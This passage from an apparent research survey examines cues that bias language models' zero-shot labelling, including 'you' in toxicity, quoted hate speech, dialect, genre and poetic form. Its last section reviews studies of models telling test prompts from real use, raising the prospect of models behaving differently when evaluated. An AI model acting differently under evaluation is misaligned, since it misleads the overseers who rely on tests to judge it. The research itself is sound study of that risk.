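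5. Read the records whose labels changed. If gold labels are available, choose the rendering on one half of them and measure its accuracy on the other half, because the best of several formats on a small sample is partly lucky.

After that, every incoming text should go through the same converter. This also prevents misleading comparisons between groups. Without this step, if one hospital sends CSV files and another sends plain text, a difference in their rates of "urgent" cases could come from the file formats.

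## Words in the text that trigger the wrong label

Sending every text through the same converter keeps the layout constant, but single words in a text can still lead a model to choose the wrong label. The best-documented case is the word "you" in news comments, which Yue and Vance tested on seven models: Claude Haiku 5.5, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B labelled all 1.25 million comments, from about 271,000 reply threads. The other five models labelled a sample of 60,668.

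Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1 percent of those without a second-person word ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) and 50.9 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the comment's other raters, flagged 5.9 and 10.0 percent. So people also react to second-person words, or to something that accompanies them, but far less than Haiku does. The difference appeared within each of five bands of comment length, so it isn't due to longer comments. Haiku's rate also rose from 8.3 to 42.9 percent among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or offensive in any other way, so mild rudeness noticed by a minority of raters doesn't explain the difference either.

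Yue and Vance set the threshold for each of seven models so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd did. Each model was still between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none.

### From a word to a trend

Replies usually address the person they answer, so second-person words such as "you" are more common deeper in a thread. They appear in 23 percent of non-toxic comments that open a thread and 61 percent of those six or more replies down. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 percent of non-toxic comments without a second-person word and 30 percent of those with one. It will flag 14.6 percent of the non-toxic opening comments and 22.2 percent of those six or more replies down, so a researcher who relies on it will conclude that discussions become more toxic as they go on.

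Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per reply level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to Haiku's. Haiku's trend adds 4.7 points by the fifth reply level, in a corpus where only 7.6 percent of comments are toxic. Overall agreement with human labels can't reveal such an error because it pools comments from all depths. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false positives no longer rose with depth. But comments that address someone may also contain more questions and more disagreement, so this comparison alone doesn't show that second-person words cause the error.

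### Rewriting "you" as "they"

To find the cause, they built minimal pairs by using a fixed rule to replace second-person pronouns with third-person ones in all 24,116 comments of the sample that had any. The two Claude models labelled both versions. Haiku labelled "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic and "They're lecturing a fence post" not toxic. The rewriting shrank the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's by two thirds, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, and removed it entirely within single threads. For Sonnet, it removed 73 percent of the overall gap.

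The rule is crude and sometimes produces phrases like "I bet them're wrong". As a check, Yue and Vance had Sonnet paraphrase about 1,500 clearly non-toxic replies twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with the same tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the first set and 18.1 percent of the second. The rule had lowered Haiku's rate by about as much, from 28.4 to 19.5 percent, so broken grammar doesn't explain the drop. The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies without a second-person word, raised Haiku's rate from 9.8 to 14.6 percent.

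Haiku's false-positive rate was about 39 points higher on comments with four or more second-person words than on comments with none, and rewriting those comments lowered it by 12 points. Most of the difference must therefore come from things that stay in the comment when the pronoun changes, perhaps a challenge or a sarcastic question. The trend with thread depth shrinks by a larger share, because removing the pronoun lowered flags by 2.9 points among opening comments and by 8.9 points among deeper replies, where "you" usually means the person being answered.

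The edit may also change more than form. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the person it answers, while the version with "they" talks about someone else. Toxicity here depends partly on whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, so a different label for the second version could be reasonable. No human raters judged the rewritten comments. Surprisingly, none of the raters of the original comment called it toxic. Some of Haiku's errors are probably correct answers that the crowd missed.

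### Showing the comment being answered

The raters and the models had seen each comment alone. When Yue and Vance also showed Haiku the earlier comment (the parent), the distortion among replies grew from +1.29 to +1.59 points per level, even though the parent should help a reader see that "you" is simply the other person in the conversation. Sonnet's distortion barely changed, from +1.41 to +1.42. In contrast, context made people less likely to call a reply toxic. For the 9,903 replies that were also labeled by raters who saw the parent, those raters called 1.2 percent toxic, compared with 7.2 percent for the original raters.

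Further tests suggest why context didn't help. Comparing only replies with the same number of second-person words in both comments removed nearly all of the rise in Haiku's false positives. But rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the distortion (about half for Sonnet) among replies where either comment addressed someone. So when the parent comment is included, "you" is mostly a sign of the exchanges Haiku over-flags, and only a smaller part of the reason it over-flags them. The model probably mistakes two people addressing each other for a quarrel, and the parent adds more signs of one, whereas people seem to use the same information to recognise an ordinary answer.

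Clearer instructions, labelled examples and extended reasoning didn't help either. In a fresh run of the original prompt, the distortion was +1.24. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic by itself raised the distortion by 0.26, adding eight labelled examples raised it by 0.29, and extended reasoning raised it to +2.07. The original prompt's definitions also address the rater as "you", but rewriting them in the third person, with a note that any "you" in the comment means another reader, made no significant difference.

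### Where the effect is weak or absent

On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, Yue and Vance asked Haiku each dataset's own question, such as whether a comment contains a personal attack. Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than those without, compared with 16.9 points on the news comments. On the Wikipedia pages, comments don't address the other person more often as a conversation goes on, so the bias creates no rising trend there. In conversations between people and chatbots, second-person words made no difference to Haiku's false-positive rate. More than half of the harmless turns in that dataset address the other party, so "you" is hardly a sign of conflict. Gemma 3 27B also flagged too many harmless news comments containing "you", but when its threshold was set to match the crowd's rate, its trend did not differ significantly from the crowd's.

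The raters may have missed a real rise in hostility, since most of the news comments had only four raters. Among comments that most raters labeled non-toxic, the deeper ones got slightly more votes for attacking someone's identity, and the site's moderators rejected more of them. Both increases were at most a quarter as steep as the rise in Haiku's false positives, so real hostility may account for a little of Haiku's trend, but not most of it. All the corpora are in English, and the only commercial models tested were Claude models.

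### Repeating an insult in order to criticise it

People sometimes repeat offensive words in order to object to them. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses the phrase, while someone who replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on this distinction with pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The two texts in a pair shared a run of 3.4 words on average. The models labelled each text without being given examples.

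GPT-4, the best of the models, wrongly labelled 8.9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates were 11.1 and 22.1 percent. Particular topics seemed to trigger the errors. GPT-4 tended to mislabel some replies that discussed "mRNA" or "gene therapy", but did better when the writer openly mentioned "lies" or "fake news". It also made more errors on replies with quotation marks, although these should make a mention easier to recognise. Among replies to hate speech, it wrongly flagged 28.6 percent of those with quotation marks and 7.2 percent of those without. The higher rate implies only two errors in seven texts, but the difference was similar for misinformation (25.0 against 9.8 percent).

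Unlike the advice about "you", explaining to GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful helped, lowering its false-positive rate on replies to hate speech to 5.4 percent. Adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning lowered that rate to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements GPT-4 caught fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. The explanation may have helped because one sentence can state how mentioning hateful language differs from using it, whereas no short rule separates a lively argument from a toxic one.

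Smaller models can fail almost completely when a text quotes hate speech to condemn it. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three of them on HateCheck, a set of artificial sentences written to expose classifiers' weaknesses. Llama 3 8B, the best of the three overall, misjudged 93.75 percent of the sentences of this type, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" The test is harsher than the one by Gligorić and colleagues because each sentence contains a complete hateful statement instead of a few shared words. More detailed definitions of hate speech generally made Llama worse on misleading but harmless sentences. Naming exceptions in the definition helped on such sentences. For Mistral 7B, a definition with exceptions lowered errors from 34.8 percent with no definition to 23.3 percent. All of these models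 are now old, and current large ones probably make the mistake less often.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Dialect can also bias the human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. A zero-shot classifier doesn't learn from such a dataset, but a researcher may still test it on one. If the gold labels are biased against a dialect, a classifier with the same bias will look accurate.

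The bias also appears in newer studies, but most of them don't test zero-shot labeling. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a popular trained classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4 percent less often on texts in African American English and frequently ranked such texts lower. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is closer to a controlled test of general language models because it uses tweets with the same intent in both dialects. The models linked the African American English versions to more negative stereotypes, and the bias grew when they saw both versions together. However, linking a writer to a negative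 stereotype is different from labeling the tweet toxic, so the size of the effect on zero-shot toxicity labels remains uncertain.

A more direct test uses slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed as a sign of pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems then labelled the posts. Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority of the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, for which nearly every system scored below zero. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59 percent of the posts, and only two systems,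 with definitions added to their prompts, did better.

Some of this failure may come from missing information, because the annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a short post may not reveal. The comparison is also rough for some moderation systems, because Chance and Chang counted their verdict of "unsafe" as "derogatory". WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots. Definitions of the two uses improved the scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B. ShieldGemma improved most, after a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. That sentence also made it more lenient towards derogatory uses, but only about half as much.

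### Entertainment news and the look of falsehood

Writing style could also act as a cue. Celebrity news is vivid and personal, like many invented stories, so a model might take its style as a sign of falsehood. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to judge from the text alone whether articles were real or fake. The main comparison used 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard news stories, on topics such as politics or crime, all of them real and from the same collection.

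DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5 percent of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 7.4 percent of the hard news, a gap of 10.1 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 8.8 points (20.9 against 12.1 percent). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely labeled real articles as fake and showed no significant gap.

Lai tested whether style causes the gap and found no sign that it does. DeepSeek rewrote 50 entertainment stories in the style of hard news while keeping their claims. It called five of them fake before the rewrite and five after, though not the same five. GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 after, correcting two errors and making seven new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few errors to correct, the test can't rule out a modest effect of style.

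The models' stated reasons suggest that the subject matters more than the wording. In 85 false positives that Lai read, the most common reason was that claims about private life are impossible to verify, and the next was that entertainment journalism in general is untrustworthy. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but these are consistent with the failure of the rewriting, since putting a story about a secret wedding into sober prose doesn't change its subject.

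In Lai's test, telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected 77 of 155 false positives, and the model still caught about as many fake stories. Chance probably contributed, because rerunning the original prompt had already changed 94 of 249 verdicts, and the 155 were those that stayed wrong. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same role corrected only 3 of 33 errors.

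### When a word is good evidence

A defender of these models could reply that using cues is simply good reasoning. If insults contain "you" more often than friendly comments do, the word is evidence, and a careful reader of an ambiguous comment should take it into account. Bayes' rule gives the proper weight. Let *w* be the word, *r* the rest of the comment, *T* toxic and *N* not toxic:

$$\frac{P(T \mid w, r)}{P(N \mid w, r)} = \frac{P(T \mid r)}{P(N \mid r)} \times \frac{P(w \mid T, r)}{P(w \mid N, r)}$$

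The first factor on the right is the odds that the comment is toxic, given the rest of its text. The second is how much more likely the word is in a toxic comment than in a non-toxic one, given the same remaining text.

Yue and Vance's counts give a rough estimate of the second factor for news comments in general. About 48 percent of the toxic comments in their sample contain a second-person word, compared with about 39 percent of the non-toxic ones, a ratio of 1.2. If the rest of a comment makes toxicity 48 percent likely, a second-person word raises this to 53 percent, and the label reasonably changes. If the rest makes it 5 percent likely, the word raises it to 6 percent. "You" can therefore reasonably decide a close case, but it shouldn't cause a model to label a recommendation to read an awesome article as toxic. For that comment even 1.2 is too high, because a friendly writer would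 use "you" there.

A cue that is usually informative can also mislead a model even when the text is clear. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained an older model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a few examples. When two sentences share most of their words, the second often does follow from the first. On test pairs with heavy overlap, the model was right 98.7 percent of the time when the second sentence followed and 7.4 percent when it didn't. For instance, it accepted that "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president advised the doctor". Both sentences are unambiguous, so the overlap should not have influenced the label.

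The weight given to a cue should also depend on where the text appears. "You" is routine in conversations between a person and a chatbot, and Haiku correctly ignored a single "you" there. The word is also more routine deep in a comment thread than at the top. A model that gives it the same weight everywhere could be accurate on average and still overestimate toxicity in deep replies, which is enough to create a false trend.

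Toxicity is usually defined by what a comment says and how it treats people, not by the dialect it is written in. Even if comments in one dialect were toxic more often in some dataset, a moderator who relied on dialect would remove harmless comments because of what other people with the same dialect had written.

Edit tests are therefore most informative on texts whose category is clear both before and after the edit, such as the friendly recommendation. If changing "you" to "they" in "You should be ashamed" switches the label, the new label may be right, because the comment no longer attacks the person it replies to.

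## Conventions of genre and quotation

Writers use conventions of genre and quotation to signal what kind of text they are writing, whereas nobody writes "you" in a comment to signal what kind of comment it is. Readers take quotation marks as a sign of speech, line breaks as a sign of verse, and "Dear Sir" as the start of a letter. A classifier that ignored these conventions would lose useful information.

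A convention defines a category if removing it takes the text out of the category. A letter without "Dear Sir" is still a letter, so the greeting often appears in letters but doesn't define them. Whether fourteen lines define a sonnet, or quotation marks define speech, depends on the codebook. If the codebook defines speech as "text in quotation marks", the marks determine the label, but if it defines speech as "words a character says", they are only evidence.

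### Speech without quotation marks

In direct speech, a narrator reports a character's words exactly. McHale (2009) writes in *Speech Representation* that typography usually marks the change from narrator to character. For *NightmareDiscourseBench*, Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh (2026) collected novels in which typography often doesn't mark this change. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) has no quotation marks, so only phrases like "said he" show that someone is talking, as in "Said he, Why don't you wear your usual clothes?" In Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, by contrast, the narrator says that arriving early at the opera is "not the thing", using quotation marks for irony around words that no character speaks.

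The benchmark contains samples of about 3,000 words from twelve novels. Two students tagged 621 passages, and an expert settled their disagreements. The final set has 556 passages of direct speech, 34 of embedded text such as letters, 15 of direct thought and 16 of "other", which includes ironic quotation marks. On average, the students agreed on 96 percent of the passages, but they agreed on only 79.5 percent in *Pamela*, so people evidently rely on quotation marks too.

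Carroll and colleagues then tested BookNLP, a widely used toolkit for analysing fiction. It is a trained pipeline, not a zero-shot model, and it finds speech by looking for text in quotation marks. Its average F1 was 0.77 on the new benchmark, compared with 0.88, 0.85 and 0.74 on three older datasets. Relying on quotation marks works well for most novels but fails completely for some, such as *Pamela*, where BookNLP should find nothing. If it scored zero there, its average on the other eleven novels would be 0.84.

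Two of the older datasets can hide this weakness because their gold labels follow the quotation-mark convention. LitBank, on which BookNLP did best, labels only speech in quotation marks. Quote Annotator labels everything in quotation marks, yet BookNLP scored only 0.5 to 0.6 on three of that dataset's six novels. Quotation marks can be hard to detect even when present. In *Lorna Doone*, single quotation marks enclose a dialect full of apostrophes, as in "wi'", and a program can mistake an apostrophe for the end of a speech.

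Carroll and colleagues are still developing a method based on a large language model and report no scores for it. The closest zero-shot results are for related tasks. In *Says Who?*, Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) had models label focalization, the perspective from which a passage tells its story. GPT-4o's F1 was 84.79 percent, comparable to that of trained human annotators. Punctuation doesn't mark perspective, so the model presumably relied on wording. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 identify the speaker of each quotation. It matched the best existing system on a novel outside its training data, but the task starts from passages already known to be speech.

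Trained models do worse on speech without quotation marks. In *Speaking on Their Behalf*, Al-Laith, Conroy and colleagues (2026) trained four models on Danish and Norwegian novels. F1 was 0.85 to 0.89 for direct speech and 0.60 to 0.70 for indirect speech, such as "Anna asked if Kramer could speak with her". The missing quotation marks may be one reason, but indirect speech also made up only 1.7 percent of the words, so the models had few examples to learn from.

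One could easily build a zero-shot test by deleting the quotation marks from some chapters and adding them around a few ironic phrases in others. A model that recognises speech should give most passages the same labels as before. Some labels may change, because the students also agreed less on *Pamela*.

### Genre when the topic changes

Genre definitions can involve both a text's purpose and its layout. Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023), in *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections*, sorted web texts into nine categories. They define "instruction" by its purpose, telling readers how to do something, so numbered steps may appear in such texts but aren't part of the definition. They define "forum" as people discussing a topic in the form of comments, which makes layout part of the definition. They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classify texts without examples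 and called the approach promising, at a time when good genre classifiers needed many labelled texts.

Most genres are independent of topic, since a review can be about a film or a history book. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2025) tested whether models can distinguish genre from topic. The experiment was few-shot, not zero-shot. Each prompt contained five labelled examples, and the model chose between two genres for each new text. GPT-4o was right 90.4 percent of the time when the examples shared the new text's topic and 68.8 percent when they didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The prompt didn't describe the genres, so the model had to infer the difference between them from the five examples and could have mistaken a difference in topic for one in genre.

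The researchers then told the models to use features such as tone, sentence structure and purpose, and to ignore topic and length. GPT-4o's accuracy with off-topic examples rose to 76.0 percent, which closed about 7 points of the 21.6-point gap. The gain of up to 20 points that the paper highlights comes from its other task, distinguishing AI-generated text from human writing, where GPT-4o rose from 65.2 to 85.2 percent.

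Both figures may overstate how far the instructions reduced the influence of topic. Roussinov and colleagues tried the instructions only with off-topic examples, so it is unclear how much the instructions would have helped with on-topic ones. On AI-generated text, GPT-4o with instructions and off-topic examples exceeded the 82.8 percent it had reached with on-topic examples, which suggests that the instructions also helped more generally. Each accuracy comes from only 250 texts, so the 7-point gain on genre amounts to 18 texts.

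A zero-shot prompt has no examples whose topics could mislead the model, but the model may still associate reviews with films. Listing the relevant features in the prompt is an easy precaution. When the researchers removed this list, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.0 to 72.8 percent. When they instead removed the explanation of what counts as topic, it fell to 74.4 percent.

Standard openings can reveal a text's genre, just as lettered options can reveal an exam. Roussinov and colleagues took their gold labels from the source of each text, so everything in a collection of Amazon reviews counted as a review. Posts from the site StackExchange open with a question, and a classifier could learn to recognise the site instead of the genre. To prevent this, the researchers used 1,000 characters from a random position in each text, from which human raters could still identify the topic and genre about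 90 percent of the time. Random sampling removes most openings but not a site's other conventions, and the researchers acknowledge that formatting may still have made the task easier.

### Recognising a genre or remembering the book

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, removed even more context, using excerpts of only 20 to 50 words. They took 1,800 excerpts from thirty novels and asked Llama-3-8B, without further training, to classify each as fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery or science fiction. The model was right for 56.9 percent of the excerpts, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The prompt included two worked examples, so this is not quite zero-shot.

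Memory could explain much of this result. A model that can identify a sentence as coming from *Dracula* can label it horror without recognising anything frightening in it. When Hicke and Mimno asked for the author instead, Llama-3-8B named the right one for 42.1 percent of the same excerpts. If it also gave the right genre for all of those, it would need to be right on only about 26 percent of the rest, barely better than guessing, to reach 56.9 percent overall.

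Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, provides better evidence of genre recognition. It chose the right genre for 44.4 percent of the excerpts but named the author of only four. It could still have recognised a character's name without being able to name the author, but it is unlikely to have memorised most of the books.

Hicke and Mimno also trained both models on labelled excerpts and then altered the test texts. Removing punctuation or capital letters hardly affected genre classification, while shuffling the words lowered accuracy considerably. Models therefore seem to rely more on word order than on punctuation or capital letters to identify a novel's genre, at least when trained for the task.

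### Sonnets, haiku and remembered poems

Memorisation is an even bigger problem with poems, which are short and appear on many websites. Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, tested models on more than 4,100 poems in over twenty forms. GPT-4 and GPT-4o recognised fixed forms well, including rare ones such as the sestina, which repeats the same six end words in a set pattern. Models had more trouble with forms defined by a poem's subject or its shape on the page.

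These patterns define the forms, so matching them is not a shortcut. Poems that break the pattern are more interesting tests. One, a haiku by Matthew Rohrer, is unusually long and doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable count. All the models except GPT-4o identified it as a haiku, while most of the fifteen literary scholars in a small survey did not. Either the models recognized features of haiku beyond the syllable count, or they recognized this particular poem.

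The researchers checked for memory in three ways:

- They gave GPT-4 a poem's title, author and first line and asked for the next five lines. If the answer shared any run of five words with the original, they counted the poem as memorised. By this measure, GPT-4 had memorised 41 percent of the poems.
- They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for each line. They found no line at all from 57 percent of the poems, although the training data of closed models may contain them.
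- They digitised 323 poems from printed books with little or no online presence. Models classified these about as well as the others.

The printed poems are the best evidence that models aren't relying on memory, but Walsh and colleagues call the overall results inconclusive. Reciting a poem is also different from remembering its label. A model may have read on a study site that a poem is a pantoum without being able to quote it, or may be able to recite a poem but still have to work out its form. Titles can also reveal the form, as in Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", so the researchers ran the test with and without them.

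In *GhazalBench* (2026), all models did better than chance at choosing a famous verse over the same words in a different order. Ordinary knowledge of grammar could explain this, so scrambling a poem's words doesn't isolate memory. Using unpublished poems is a safer way to rule memory out. For *Poller* (2026), Wang, Wong and colleagues obtained forty unpublished poems from five Chinese poets, but used them to test interpretation, not recognition of form.

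### Rhyme, punctuation and AI authorship

No convention determines whether a person or an AI wrote a poem, so formal cues can only correlate with authorship. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 4 31B labeled 5,970 poems as human or AI-generated without being given examples. It was right for 90.0 percent of them, compared with 74.7 percent for always answering "AI".

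Sixteen people judged 180 of the poems and were right 44.7 percent of the time. The gap between their accuracy and Gemma's is hard to interpret because they rated the poems on five criteria and were never asked for an overall verdict.

Gemma rated each poem on the same five criteria, one of which was punctuation and spacing. For each, it had to say how likely the poem was to be AI-generated. On punctuation and spacing, its most common rating was "unlikely", both for human and for AI poems and both when its final label was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that the rating did little to separate the two groups. It doesn't show that punctuation had no influence on the label:

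- The most common rating hides the others. Gemma could have answered "unlikely" for 90 percent of the human poems and 55 percent of the AI poems, which would be a useful difference.
- The prompt supplied the criterion, so Gemma had to comment on punctuation whether or not it affected the label.
- The researchers removed long dashes from the AI poems and standardised their spacing. If the human poems kept their dashes, a dash would have been a sign of a human author. If they didn't, Gemma had less punctuation to judge.

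A more direct test would be to change only the punctuation and count how many labels switch. Punctuation can be a strong cue for detecting poems written by some models. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports that an earlier trained detector using punctuation and spacing scored 95.4 on poems by Qwen2-72B but 58.6 on poems by Llama-3.1-70B, where 50 is chance.

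Gemma's output also included the main factor behind each label. For AI poems it identified correctly, the most common reason was a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme (36.7 percent). Rhyme is a plausible cue. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compared 5,700 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 3,700 published ones and found a strong tendency towards rhyme and four-line stanzas in the models' poems. But people also write predictable rhymes, and Gemma's output gave the same reason for 30.1 percent of the human poems it mislabelled as AI.

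When Gemma correctly identified a poem as human-written, the most common reason was non-standard grammar and spelling, including text-speak (47.0 percent). All the human poems came from eleven authors, and "love u" was among their most frequent phrases. Gemma may have recognised the habits of a few people who write this way, and could do worse on poets who spell conventionally.

Regular rhyme can't distinguish AI poems from human ones if the form is strict enough, because human poets have to follow the same rules. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), which tested models on classical Chinese poetry, GPT-4.1 detected less than 7 percent of the AI poems, whichever model had written them. The paper concludes that the strict form hides the usual traces of AI writing, although GPT-4.1 may also have been biased against answering "AI".

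### A poem printed as prose

Changing the layout of a text can show whether a model relies on line breaks to recognise verse. The texts should be new, because a model that remembers a famous poem will recognise it in any layout. This quatrain has regular metre and rhyme:

> The kettle sang, the window wept,  
> the cat lay folded on the chair,  
> and all the while my mother slept  
> the winter combed her silver hair.

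Printed as prose, it becomes "The kettle sang, the window wept, the cat lay folded on the chair, and all the while my mother slept the winter combed her silver hair." The opposite edit breaks a public notice into lines:

> The council will close  
> the bridge on Monday  
> for repairs, and buses  
> will take the river road.

A third edit keeps the quatrain's images but removes its metre and rhyme: "The kettle was singing and the window was weeping. The cat lay folded on a cushion, and winter combed my mother's silver hair while she dozed."

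Suppose the codebook defines verse as text with regular metre and rhyme. The table gives the label to expect if the model relies on one feature alone.

| Text | Line breaks | Poetic vocabulary | Metre and rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quatrain in lines | verse | verse | verse |
| Quatrain as prose | prose | verse | verse |
| Notice as prose | prose | prose | prose |
| Notice in lines | verse | prose | prose |
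| Loosened quatrain as prose | prose | verse | prose |

The last column contains the correct labels under this definition. The original quatrain and the ordinary prose notice can't distinguish the three explanations, and a typical test set consists almost entirely of texts like these. Without the loosened quatrain, a model that reacts to silver hair and weeping windows would look as if it had recognised the metre.

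The correct answers depend on how the category is defined. If "verse" means any text divided into lines, the first column is right. The broader category "poem" is harder to test this way. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* uses a collection that includes 475 prose poems, which have no verse lines, and some poets make poems by breaking ordinary notices into lines. A model's decision to call the bridge notice a poem may therefore be defensible.

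Wording alone can often distinguish poetry from prose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than Words*, trained small models to tell single sentences of poetry from sentences in novels. The best reached an F1 of 0.97 in English, while scores in the other five languages were at most 0.89. The result shows that the sentences contain information that separates the two genres, but these models learned from labelled examples, and a zero-shot model may not use that information. Some of the information may come from layout, if the sentences kept the capital letters that begin each line in many older poems.

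The line breaks also have to reach the model. *so much depends / upon / a whitespace* (Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) examined 19,000 published poems and found that common ways of processing text can produce very different versions of a poem's spacing. If a converter joins the lines, the two versions of the quatrain become identical, and the model will seem completely insensitive to layout.

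## Telling test prompts from real use

Test prompts and prompts from real use usually differ in format. A typical test prompt is a science question with four lettered options, while a typical real one is "can u make this email to my landlord sound less angry". However, a prompt's category depends on its purpose, not its format. Researchers care whether language models can tell the two categories apart because a model that recognises tests might behave differently in them.

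### Asking models directly

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts of interactions with language models from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half:

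$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

Suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same if the wording of the question raises every score equally. A model with a high AUC can therefore still label far too many transcripts as tests.

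Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench* that the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working through tasks with tools. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) puts the human score at about 0.92.

For their benchmark, Li and colleagues gathered 413 test and 333 real transcripts and wrote or borrowed twenty questions about them. Seventeen are direct questions about whether the transcript comes from a test. The other three are about whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone, whether the requester seems to know the right answer already, and whether the conversation feels unplanned. A transcript's score is the share of questions that the model answers "test". Because a question that works for one model can fail for another, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions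 for each model. Choosing them required labels, so the method is not strictly zero-shot.

Scores for twelve models ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, so models released since March 2026 may well do better.

These scores don't show how the models recognise tests. Sessions with tools make up 44 percent of the real transcripts and 24 percent of the test transcripts. Labelling every session with tools as real and every plain chat as a test would therefore give an AUC of 0.60. The models did much better, but they could also have used many other such differences between the two sets.

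### Cues in the reply and in the request

How test-like a transcript seems to a language model can depend on which model wrote the replies in it. Li and colleagues had six models score real transcripts for how test-like they seemed. Each transcript contained replies from one of the same six models. Since all the transcripts were real, the choice of replying model shouldn't have affected the scores, but it explained 11.25 percent of their variation. All six judges rated the transcripts with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

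People may bring different tasks to different models. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers kept only the user's first message and paired it with either the original reply or one written by the judge itself. Opus 4.5's transcripts again looked the least test-like with the original replies, but they looked the most test-like with the judge's replies. The style of the original replies had outweighed the cues in the requests, although style has little to do with whether a user is real.

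It is also unclear what counts as a test. GPT-5.4 answered "benchmark" at least 89 percent of the time when asked whether certain software and office tasks came from a benchmark (a standard test set) or from real use. But it chose measurement at most 5 percent of the time when asked whether the motive was to get something done or to measure the model. Both answers are defensible for a test that uses realistic work. One spreadsheet request included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as proof of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too.

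Small models seem to rely heavily on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to label prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and about 60 percent from models with about 12 billion. The larger models more often mentioned a known benchmark or inferred the purpose of the request.

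The researchers also estimated how much each token contributed to the label. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5 percent of the tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution, compared with about 45 percent in the larger one. They used prompts written to contain formatting cues or artificial details, which probably made such cues look more important than they usually are.

### Crossing purpose with format

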